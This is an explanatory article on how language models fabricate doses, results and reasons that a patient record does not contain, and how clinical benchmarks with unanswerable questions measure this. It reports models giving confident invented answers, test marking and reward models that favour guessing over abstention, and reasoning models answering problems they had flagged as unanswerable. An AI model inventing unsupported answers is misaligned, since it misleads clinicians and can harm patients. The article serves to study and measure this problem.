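# How language models invent answers that a patient record does not contain, and how clinical tests measure it

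## What does it mean for a model to invent an answer about a patient record?

A language model asked about a patient's record sometimes gives a specific detail, such as a dose, a test result, or a reason for stopping a drug, that appears nowhere in the record. Such a reply is a *fabrication*, which means a specific answer to a question about a document that nothing in the document supports. "Hallucination" is a more familiar and broader term, because it also covers false statements about the world, such as a wrong account of what a drug does.

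Fabrication has become a practical problem because hospitals are building language models into their record systems. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes assistants that let clinicians use one chat window, instead of the older search tools, to ask about a patient's history, find notes from earlier visits and request summaries.

### The model and the record

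A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the reply is complete. When a doctor asks about a patient record, the record and the question go into the same sequence. This text is the model's *context*, and the *context window* is the most text it can take in. The record usually has a strong effect on the probabilities, but the patterns of medical writing that the model learned in training also affect them. The reply can therefore include phrases assembled from those patterns, in the same confident prose as phrases copied from the record.

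An electronic health record (EHR) is the file that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* (Williams, 2021) groups the data in it into demographics, vital signs, diagnoses, procedures, medications and laboratory tests. Doctors, nurses and other staff also add free-text notes. The most important note for this subject is the discharge summary, or discharge letter, which the hospital issues when a patient leaves. *A retrospective analysis of discharge summaries from a tertiary care hospital* (Ge, Davis and Jain, 2021) describes it as a synopsis of the stay and the main means of communication between the hospital and the patient's general practitioner (GP).

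Real patient records are long and have grown fast. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes already on file when adults arrived at two emergency departments of one Wisconsin health system. In 2006, the year the record system went live, the median chart held 5 notes and 1,735 words. By 2022 it held 359 notes and 58,662 words, or 98,308 tokens, and nearly one in five visits involved a chart longer than *Moby Dick*. These counts exclude laboratory and radiology reports. The models compared in *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a test built on long patient histories, have context windows of 128,000 to 400,000 tokens. The median Wisconsin chart would fit in any of these windows, but the very longest charts would exceed even the largest.

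### Four cases in a two-letter record

A much smaller record is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose a woman of 74 has two discharge letters on file and nothing else:

> *March.* Admitted with pneumonia, recovered on antibiotics. No diabetes. Home on amlodipine.
>
> *September.* Admitted after a fall with a broken wrist, now in plaster. Continue amlodipine. GP to review in two weeks.

Amlodipine is a common tablet for high blood pressure. Neither letter gives its dose, and neither mentions her kidney function or warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

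| Case | Question | Reply that the letters support | Reply that they do not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | Which regular medicine does she take? | Amlodipine | "None" |
| Denied | Does she have diabetes? | No | "The letters do not mention diabetes" |
| Silent | What dose of amlodipine does she take? | The letters do not give a dose | "5 mg once daily" |
| False premise | Why was her warfarin stopped? | The letters do not mention warfarin | "Because of the risk of bleeding after her fall" |

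"No diabetes" in a record is information, because it means somebody considered the diagnosis and ruled it out. This denied case is easy to confuse with the silent one, since neither gives the reader a disease to write down. A model that reports the record as silent about diabetes here commits a *false abstention*, which means reporting silence when the record does contain the answer.

A question about the dose of amlodipine, by contrast, is an *unanswerable question*, meaning that the supplied record neither states the answer nor allows a reader to infer it. The right reply is *abstention*, or telling the user that the record does not contain the answer. A question about her kidney function is also unanswerable, and more obviously so, because the letters contain nothing about her kidneys. The dose question is a *near-miss question*, which looks answerable because it uses a detail that does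 appear in the record, in this case the name of the drug. Some papers call such questions adversarial.

The warfarin question asks for a reason and assumes that she was on warfarin and that somebody stopped it. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) sorted 800 unanswerable questions in six languages by type, and one type is the "false premise" question, which rests on an incorrect assumption. With a patient record, the premise may be merely unsupported, in which case the reply should say only that the record does not support it. Supplying a reason would be a fabrication, and so would "she has never taken warfarin", because two short letters cannot establish that. If the question were "When did her diabetes begin?", the reply could correct the premise, since the March letter contradicts it.

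Researchers who wrote programs to read clinical notes needed these distinctions well before chatbots. *Recognizing obesity and comorbidities in sparse data* (2009) reports a competition in which 30 teams classified obesity and fifteen related diseases in discharge summaries as Present, Absent, Questionable or Unmentioned. *Comparison of MetaMap and cTAKES for entity extraction in clinical notes*, which reused the data, explains that "Unmentioned", the equivalent of the silent case, means the summary has no information about the disease.

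The competition also had two sets of correct labels. "Textual" labels recorded what the summary explicitly reported, and "intuitive" labels recorded how medical professionals read it. These can differ. Neither of the woman's letters contains a diagnosis of high blood pressure, but a doctor who saw amlodipine on the list would suspect it (angina is another possibility). *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that this kind of medical inference is not fabrication, and that earlier studies with strict grounding criteria made no allowance for it. The definition of an unanswerable question makes some allowance, because it excludes questions whose answers a reader can infer. "She probably has high blood pressure, since she takes amlodipine" is an inference that states its grounds, whereas "Hypertension since 2011" is a fabrication because it gives a dated diagnosis that neither letter contains.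 Some cases will fall in between, and anyone who builds a test has to decide how to classify them.

### Other errors that look similar

A model can also get these letters wrong without inventing anything. If it replies that the woman has diabetes, it has misread a stated fact. If it leaves the amlodipine out of a summary, it has omitted a stated fact. If it describes amlodipine as an antibiotic, it has made an error about medicine in general, which would be wrong whatever the record contained.

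Real output contains both fabrication and misreading. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested small models on reports of mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from an artery in the brain. One model fabricated an artery and an arterial segment that the report's findings never mentioned. The errors also included misreadings, such as classing a successful procedure as unsuccessful. The study counts both kinds of error as hallucinations.

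Counting different kinds of error together makes published rates hard to compare. The checking prompt in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) has separate questions for values that are not in the retrieved data, values that contradict the data, and completeness. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* separates false medical facts from errors about the supplied context, but puts neglect, distortion and fabrication of that context into a single class.

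*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) breaks down its overall hallucination rate by type of error. Doctors checked 450 clinical notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary-care consultations, and found no basis in the transcript for 191 of the 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. Of these, 82 were fabrications in the narrow sense, about 0.6% of all sentences. Another 56 were negations, which contradicted what was said in the consultation and so count as misreading. Omissions were more common, at 3.45% of transcript sentences, but less dangerous. The doctors judged that 16.7% of omissions could change diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with 44% of hallucinations. Fabrications appeared mainly in the plan section of the note, where colleagues and patients look for instructions.

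The model in that study dates from 2023, so the rates are out of date. They are also a poor guide to how models handle unanswerable questions. A model writing a note can leave out a subject that never came up, but a model asked directly about her kidney function must either abstain or produce an answer.

A fabricated answer can be true. Many people who take amlodipine take 5 mg once a day, and the woman in the example may well be one of them. The reply is still a fabrication, because the user asked what the letters contain and nothing in them supports it. Testers can therefore mark the answer without finding out the patient's true dose. But a clinician may find the guesses right often enough to stop checking them.

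### Why silence matters in a clinic

A patient may have a condition that the record doesn't mention. Williams notes that the coded part of a record rarely contains negative findings. Researchers therefore take a missing code to mean that the patient doesn't have the disease, and cannot tell patients whose doctors checked and found nothing from those whose doctors never checked. Williams calls the result "hidden missingness", and distinguishes a "strong no", which rests on good information, from a "weak no", which does not. In the two letters, "no diabetes" is a fairly strong no. Concluding that the woman's kidneys are healthy because nobody mentioned them would be a weak no at best.

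*Impact of Electronic Health Records on Information Practices in Mental Health Contexts*, a review, cites a study of US veterans in which 45 of 110 people diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder did not have the diagnosis in their record. Clinicians, like models, can supply answers that a record does not contain. The review cites work on how clinicians search a record, which found that they may take missing information to mean the opposite. For example, if there is no note that a patient failed to follow treatment, they may assume that the patient followed it.

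Designers of health-data systems have tried to separate a recorded absence from missing information for allergies, where confusing the two can kill. HL7's *International Patient Access*, a specification for exchanging records, makes "no known allergies" an explicit coded entry. Oracle's commercial record system, documented in *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints*, also has codes for "no known allergies" and returns an empty result for "not asked". Most of what clinicians write has no code for recording that something is absent.

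Discharge letters have gaps in the same places as the example. Ge and colleagues audited 697 summaries from a Canberra cancer unit and found that the section for medicines the hospital had stopped was missing or blank in 38%. A GP reading one of those letters cannot tell whether the hospital stopped nothing or forgot to fill in the section. *Medication information completeness in discharge summaries from a Norwegian rural hospital* (Garcia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit of six British hospitals that found 67% adherence to the criteria on dosage, strength and dosing interval. The Norwegian hospital did much better on doses, but its doctors gave a reason for only 59% of the medication changes they made. The letters gave no reason for 30 of 108 discontinuations. The question "Why was it stopped?" can therefore be unanswerable even when the patient did take the drug and a doctor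 did stop it.

If the model abstains, the clinician knows that information is missing and can try to find it. *Missing Clinical Information in NHS hospital outpatient clinics*, an older British study, found that doctors lacked some key item of information for 15% of 1,161 patients, and that they relied on the patient for it in more than half of those cases. If the model invents a dose, the clinician has no reason to ask. "5 mg once daily" has the right units and a normal value, and nothing on the screen distinguishes it from a dose copied from a letter. GPs also act on what they take from these letters. In *General practice follow-up after hospital discharge in older adults*, 61% of discharge summaries contained a request for the practice to do something, and the requests included 384 changes to medication.

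It is also harder to confirm that a dose is absent from a record than to confirm one that is there, because the reader has to check the whole record instead of finding one line. This takes under a minute with two letters, but an emergency physician can't do it with 359 notes. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the physician has about 20 minutes for all the work on a new patient.

### The origin of tests with unanswerable questions

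The idea of measuring this directly comes from general research on reading comprehension. Until 2018, every question in the field's best-known test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), had an answer in the accompanying paragraph. A program could do well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question, without checking whether the paragraph supported it. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added 53,775 questions with no answer and called the result SQuAD 2.0. They paid people to write questions that were relevant to the paragraph and had a decoy in it, a wrong phrase of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whales and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which serves as the decoy for the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?"

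About half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions, from people and programs alike, matched the decoy exactly. Answers were scored by word overlap with the correct answer, and abstaining earned full marks if the question was unanswerable. The best program scored 66.3 and people scored 89.5. A program of the same design had scored 85.8 on the older version, in which every question was answerable. The programs had much less trouble with unanswerable questions that the researchers generated automatically, which is why near-miss questions matter so much in later work. Today's models are far stronger, so these scores are only of historical interest.

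Clinical tests adopted this design. *MedLoCoMo* cites SQuAD 2.0 as a precedent and includes near-miss questions that its answer key marks as unanswerable. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) has 1,500 questions about facts that the patient's history does not state, and the correct answer to each is "insufficient information". A model's *abstention accuracy* is the share of such unanswerable questions on which it abstains. Its *fabrication rate*, which *ClinTraceBench* calls the over-answer rate, is the remaining share. A model that abstained on 1,200 of the 1,500 questions would have an abstention accuracy of 80% and a fabrication rate of 20%.

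High abstention accuracy is easy to get, though. Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated that a program that abstained on every question would score 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions had no answer. On a test of only unanswerable questions, the same program would score 100%, but it could not tell a doctor which medicine the woman takes.

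## Why does a model answer when the record is silent?

Developers train models to be helpful, since nobody would use one that abstained on every question, and they compare models on tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an influential explanation of fabrication that starts with how developers mark those tests. It compares models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, who do best by answering every question.

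### Marking schemes that favour guessing

Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, including "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has a chance p of being right. Guessing then earns an average of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

points, and abstaining earns 0. Guessing is the better choice whenever p is above zero, even if the question asks for a stranger's birthday and the chance is one in 365.

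Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests, in subjects including science, mathematics and software repair, and found that nine use this kind of marking. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair reply that contains invented information. A developer who keeps the changes that raise a model's scores on such tests will tend to keep changes that make it guess. Giving the model documents to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still has a higher expected score than a blank when the search finds nothing.

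The remedy in the paper is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The test-maker picks a confidence threshold t, deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and gives 0 for abstaining. Answering now earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points. Multiplying by (1 − t) shows that this is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term −pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t. So answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

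With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper mistakenly prints 2, which would put the break-even point at two in three.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so abstaining is better. A guess with an 80% chance averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so answering is better. At exactly 75%, the two are equal.

This algebra works for any definition of "right", but the definition matters for patient records. Suppose that 80% of patients like the woman of 74, whose two letters mention amlodipine but no dose, take 5 mg. If the marker compares the reply with the dose she takes, "5 mg once daily" is worth giving even with a three-point penalty. The penalty discourages fabrication only if the marker checks whether the letters support the answer.

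Tests with unanswerable questions, such as SQuAD 2.0, give full marks for abstaining when the text has no answer. Even so, whether answering or abstaining scores better depends on the mix of questions. Let q be the chance that the record contains the answer, and r the chance that the model's reply is right if it does. Answering earns q × r on average and abstaining earns 1 − q. If half the questions are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, answering can't score higher on average than abstaining. If nine in ten have answers and the model gets 80% of those right, answering earns 0.72 and abstaining earns 0.1. Training on questions that nearly always have answers will therefore favour answering, even when correct abstentions earn full marks.

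The derivation is sound, but the evidence that marking schemes cause fabrication is weaker. The paper shows how developers mark ten tests, but it does not compare two copies of a model trained under different marking schemes. It reprints one suggestive result from OpenAI. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to its answers closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer rewards some replies over others.

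Training with a reward model can add to the pressure from test scores. Many developers train a model against a reward model, a second model that predicts how human raters would score a reply. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference. A clinician who rates replies without opening the record might well prefer "5 mg once daily" to "the letters do not give a dose".

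### Typical values from training

Incentives may explain why a model guesses, but the plausibility of its guesses comes from pretraining. In this first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which fits its training text well will produce some false statements even if the text contains none. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, and for some facts, such as birthdays, no pattern separates the two. They show that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

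A patient's dose of amlodipine is harder for a model to recall than a birthday, because it will normally appear nowhere in the training text, but it is easier to guess, because doses follow a pattern. The model has processed a great deal of text about other people taking amlodipine, so it can produce a likely dose without any information about this patient. It can produce the usual reason for stopping warfarin or the usual length of a course of antibiotics in the same way.

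*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows this kind of completion in its simplest form. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024, the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". The model continued with pickleball. Almost any sentence that begins this way ends with a sport, and the model had no information about which one. When the researchers asked which sport Batkin plays in chat format, which later training covers, the model replied that it could not find a sports figure of that name.

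In a medical example from the same paper, the model's reply depended partly on a diagnosis that the prompt never mentioned. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain under the right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. Components that normally respond to the word "preeclampsia", a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed those components, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

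That is what a doctor would want from a model helping with a diagnosis. It becomes a problem when someone asks what the notes contain, because a diagnosis the model inferred can influence the reply just as a written one can. The team did not test that situation, however, and extending this case to invented doses is an inference.

Models can also fill gaps correctly from their training quite often, at least for general knowledge. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave models questions with passages that lacked the full answer, and the best models were still right 35% to 62% of the time. One question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passage named the actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model had to recall the role from training.

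The paper attributes most, but not all, of these successes to pretraining. Some questions had yes-or-no answers, which random guessing would get right half the time. The incomplete passage also helped in some cases, since some correct answers remained after the researchers set aside the questions that a model could answer with no passage.

These results suggest why developers would hesitate to train models not to fill gaps, since a model that never went beyond the supplied text would do worse at many ordinary tasks. They are a poor guide to how often gap-filling succeeds with patient records. A model may have memorised a television actress's role because it is public, but a patient's dose is private, so the model can at best give the typical value.

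### Signals of a missing answer inside the model

If nothing inside a model distinguished passages that contain the answer from passages that don't, the model would have no basis for declining to answer. Researchers have used probes to test whether models make this distinction internally. As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict a property of the text, such as whether the passage answers the question. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the activations contain that information, regardless of what the model then writes.

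In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave each of three models, now well out of date, 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions with short passages. They recorded the final layer's activations at the first token of the reply, fitted a probe to separate the two groups, and tested it on new questions. As a check, they fitted another probe to the first layer, where the activations reflect individual tokens and should not indicate whether the passage contains an answer.

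The table gives the results for one of the models, Flan-UL2, on SQuAD 2.0 and two similar collections, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and the questions in MuSiQue require facts from several paragraphs. The table reports F1 scores out of 100 for detecting unanswerable questions. F1 is high only if the method detects most of the unanswerable questions and wrongly flags few answerable ones.

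| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Probe on the first layer | 39.4 | 42.2 | 15.1 |
| Probe on the final layer | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |

On Natural Questions, the model rarely abstained when it should have, yet its activations separated those questions well from the ones it should have answered. Its candidate replies also often included an abstention, ranked below an invented answer.

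A probe can detect information that has no effect on the reply, so Slobodkin and colleagues also erased the relevant pattern from Flan-UL2's activations on SQuAD 2.0. The F1 score of its replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests that the pattern influences whether the model abstains. The erasure also did some damage on answerable questions, where the share of exactly correct answers fell from 87.1% to 82.0%.

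A probe can also do well without detecting that an answer is missing, because unanswerable questions may use different words from answerable ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) measured this problem using AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. On SelfAware, which mixes factual questions with ones that have no known answer, probes on five models scored 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier that used only the words of the question, without a language model, scored 0.87.

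Wagner then used real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on false premises. The probes' scores fell sharply, to between 0.69 and 0.73, but stayed above the word-based classifier's, which fell to 0.59. Of these tests, this one most resembles the question about why the woman's warfarin was stopped, except that the Reddit questions came without a document.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) has the best control for wording. The researchers tested six recent models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before any reply. They used each MuSiQue question twice, once with its supporting paragraphs and once with a needed paragraph replaced by a similar one that lacked the answer. The question's wording therefore could not show whether the answer was present, and a word-based classifier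 scored 0.48. Probes fitted on SQuAD 2.0 scored 0.84 to 0.90 on these pairs, and probes fitted on MuSiQue scored 0.77 to 0.90 on SQuAD 2.0. Current models therefore carry a fairly general signal that a short passage lacks the answer.

It is less clear why a model answers anyway, but a plausible explanation is that it decides whether to abstain based on its confidence in its answer, which is a poor guide to whether the question has one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence in its answer predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty did. A rise of 0.1 in confidence cut the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. In Wagner's tests, classifiers that used only the model's confidence scored 0.54 to 0.67 on SelfAware and 0.50 to 0.58 on the Reddit questions. The models answered questions with false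 premises about as confidently as sound ones.

If those two findings hold together, a model will tend to reply when an answer seems likely and abstain otherwise. "Because of the risk of bleeding after her fall" is a very likely reason for stopping warfarin, so the model's confidence would be high, and the absence of warfarin from the record would do little to stop it from answering. This is a conjecture from studies of different models, and neither study tested it on patient records.

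Writing out a chain of reasoning first does not necessarily stop a model from answering an unanswerable question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) interrupted reasoning models partway through unanswerable mathematics problems and asked them either to answer or to explain why the problem had no answer. Models that went on to answer could often identify the problem as unanswerable partway through.

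All the probe results on documents come from short passages, so they do not show whether a usable signal would remain in a record as long as the median emergency chart in Wisconsin. Kamiński and colleagues report a discouraging result from trying the same probes on conversations in which the user supplied the necessary facts one message at a time. At the middle and later layers, where the probes had worked best on single passages, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models tested, which is no better than chance and sometimes worse. The probes also indicated that the user had supplied enough information a message or two too early in 74% to 98% of conversations. Like these conversations, a patient record builds up piece by piece, so a probe fitted on single paragraphs might fail on it in a similar way.

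### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not how the model turns it into a reply. Lindsey and colleagues tried to trace that process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first built a substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million components called *features*, many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. For a given prompt, they then graphed how features strengthened or weakened one another in producing the next token. Finally, they turned particular features up or down in the original model and checked whether the reply changed as the graph predicted.

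When researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays, features that respond to any question in chat format activated a group of "can't answer" features, so refusal seems to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names added to this activity. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". Turning up the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name sports more or less at random, including chess.

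The system can misfire when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The features for familiar names were weakly active and suppressed the refusal. When the team turned them down far enough, the model declined to answer. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes the sequence as a decision to answer followed by confabulation. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the finding that models recognize names. It used a related method to find internal patterns that distinguish people and things a model can recall facts about from those it can't.

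The traced questions were all about general knowledge, with no document attached, so they don't show what happens when a name is familiar but the record lacks the answer. If the same account applies to patient records, a question about the dose of amlodipine, a very familiar name, might suppress the default refusal even though the letters contain no dose. A question about an obscure trial drug might not. Familiarity in these experiments comes from training, not from a supplied document, so on this account warfarin would have the same effect as amlodipine, although the letters mention amlodipine and not warfarin.

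Lindsey and colleagues also report that the tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Some interventions had to be much stronger than the model's natural activity to have an effect. Turning up the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal, which suggests that the graph is missing part of the mechanism.

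Long documents are even harder to analyze this way. Anthropic estimates that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. The graphs also cannot explain why a model drew on one note and not another. Attention layers, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, help determine which parts of a document affect the reply, but the substitute model copies the original's attention patterns and treats them as fixed. This gap matters especially for records, because the missing explanation is much of what anyone would want to know about a reply drawn from 359 notes.

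### Partly relevant text

A patient record nearly always gives the model some relevant text, which may make it more likely to answer even when the record lacks the information needed. Joren and colleagues studied this in systems that use *retrieval*, in which software selects passages that seem relevant to a question and gives them to the model. They call a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference between relevant and sufficient context with a question about the "Page Not Found" error, which asks for the laboratory where room 404 held the central database of error messages. A passage that explains what a 404 error means is highly relevant to this question but doesn't help answer it.

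The researchers took about 1,450 questions from three general-knowledge collections and gave the models up to 6,000 tokens of text with each. They prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to label each text as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question. It was right 93% of the time on 115 examples that people had also labelled. Another automated step sorted the models' replies into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

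The models abstained less often when they received text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without text and 52% with it. GPT-4o's abstention rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. The paper suggests that any supplied text may raise a model's confidence.

Those figures are less alarming than they look. Gemini's 100% matches its result on FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, for which abstaining without a source is sensible. The text was sufficient to answer 77.4% of the FreshQA questions. If the other figures also come from FreshQA, much of the fall in abstention may be models correctly answering questions because the text gave them the information they needed.

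Wrong answers are better evidence. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% wrongly when given insufficient text. The two figures do not seem directly comparable, because the 10.2% appears to cover all the questions and the 66.1% only those for which the supplied text was insufficient, which may be harder.

Retrieved text had the opposite effect on Mistral 7B, another small model in the study. Its wrong answers fell from 63.6% to 59.4% on MuSiQue and from 60.4% to 44.2% on HotPotQA, a collection drawn from Wikipedia. Supplying text can therefore reduce wrong answers overall, even in a weak model. However, these figures combine sufficient and insufficient contexts, so the insufficient ones may still have increased wrong answers.

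People labelled 115 examples by hand, which avoids any doubt about the labels, and judged the context insufficient for 52 of them. The table shows how each model replied to those 52, with counts based on the percentages that Joren and colleagues report. The model that abstained most is listed first.

| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38 | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 8 | 12 |
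| Gemma 27B | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 | 19 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26 | 21 | 5 |

Every model abstained at least half the time, which is better than the paper's overall message suggests. But by the standard for patient records, correct answers should also count against the models, because the text did not support them. By that count, 27% to 50% of the replies were fabrications, though a few may have been reasonable inferences. The test had only 52 questions, so differences between the models mean little, and all five models date from 2024.

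The finding that partly relevant text makes models more likely to answer is therefore plausible but not well established. It is consistent with SQuAD 2.0, where decoys misled models. A cleaner experiment would ask a model for the dose of a drug under three conditions: with no record, with the record of a patient who has never taken the drug, and with a record that mentions the drug but not the dose. If partly relevant text is the cause, the model should fabricate a dose most often in the third condition, even when the records are the same length.

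## How do test-makers build a question that a record cannot answer?

To confirm that the two discharge letters do not state a dose of amlodipine, a test-maker has to check every line and then consider what a reader could work out from several lines together. For instance, the September letter gives no date for the patient's GP appointment, but a reader could calculate one from "GP to review in two weeks" and the date of the letter.

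Synonyms and inferences make it much harder to confirm that a longer record lacks an answer. Suppose a program searches a record for the word "diabetes" and finds nothing, so the test-maker marks "Does she have diabetes?" as unanswerable. The record might still contain the abbreviation "T2DM", a raised HbA1c (a blood test of long-term glucose) or a prescription for insulin. Insulin isn't quite proof, since hospitals also give it for dangerously high potassium, but a regular prescription at home would convince nearly any clinician. A model that replied "Yes, since she takes insulin" would be right, but the answer key would count the reply as a fabrication.

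Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, needed clinical notes with one known fact removed to test whether language models notice omissions. Of the 1,791 facts they mapped, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place in the note. Among critical facts that a note-writer could plausibly get wrong, 51.6% did. When the team tried to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models from different families accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. The rest failed mostly because some form of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. Each note covered a single consultation, and the problem is likely to be worse in a record with hundreds of notes.

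### Taking the answer out

The crudest method is to replace every document that could hold the answer with another patient's documents. One part of LongHealth, a test built on fictional patients, does this. In the example, the test-maker would replace both letters with those of a 58-year-old man with gallstones and ask which regular medicine the woman takes. The test-maker can be about as sure as possible that the answer is missing, because nobody wrote about her in his letters.

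But a model can tell from the name, age and sex on the letters that they belong to someone else, and abstain without checking them for a medicine. If the test-maker changes those details to match the woman's, the man's medicines appear to be hers, and the question has an answer again. Replacing only the September letter and asking which bone she broke is subtler, but the test-maker then has to check the rest of the record for the answer. The swap has some practical relevance because real records do contain misfiled letters, but clinicians are usually asking about gaps in the right patient's file.

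Deleting only the sentence that holds the answer leaves a more natural record, but other text can still reveal the answer. If the test-maker deletes "Home on amlodipine" from the March letter, "Continue amlodipine" is still there in September. If they delete "with a broken wrist", "now in plaster" still suggests a fracture. Fox and colleagues call a remaining second mention a "restatement trace" and a remaining clue a "fragment trace", and they label each edited note with what is left. Deletion also tends to skew the questions towards minor facts, because the facts that can be fully removed are mostly those the record mentions once, and critical facts are repeated more often.

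An edit can also leave a clue unrelated to the missing fact. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (Andrew, 2026) tested whether two systems could work out the order of a diagnosis and a treatment in short synthetic notes. One was a classifier built on BioClinicalBERT, an older language model for clinical text, and the other was Mistral Small 3.2 with a prompt. In some of the test notes, the editing program had left the text intact and only added a sentence stating that the timing information was missing. The classifier's answer rate fell from 100% to 3.4%, and Mistral's fell from 58.9% to zero. Both systems had reacted to the added sentence, since the original wording about timing could still be in the note.

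Andrew then had a model delete the timing information without stating in the note that it was missing. The classifier, which had learned from notes where the omission was stated, abstained on none of the 81 notes it received. Mistral detected the missing information to some extent, since its answer rate fell from 75.6% to 27.7% on the most thoroughly edited notes. Both systems would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that used only the added sentence.

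Of the 507 silent edits that passed the checks, 269 left wording from which the checking model could still infer the order of events. The same Mistral model did both the editing and the checking, so an edit that passed might have failed a check by a different model.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, used GPT-4.1-mini to identify and remove the details needed to answer medical exam questions correctly. The resulting questions are less strictly unanswerable, because an exam asks for the best diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor can often make a reasonable choice with a detail missing. Adding an explicit option to abstain increased models' uncertainty and willingness to abstain far more than deleting the details did, but a clinician typing a question into a hospital chat window doesn't offer that option.

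### Asking for something that was never there

A test-maker can also leave the record unchanged and look for a question it doesn't answer. Hospital databases list drugs, tests and procedures as coded entries, which a program can search reliably. If warfarin isn't on the woman's list, the program can generate "Why was her warfarin stopped?" without anybody reading the letters. But the list covers only what the hospital coded. If a free-text note mentions that her GP stopped warfarin years ago, the question has an answer.

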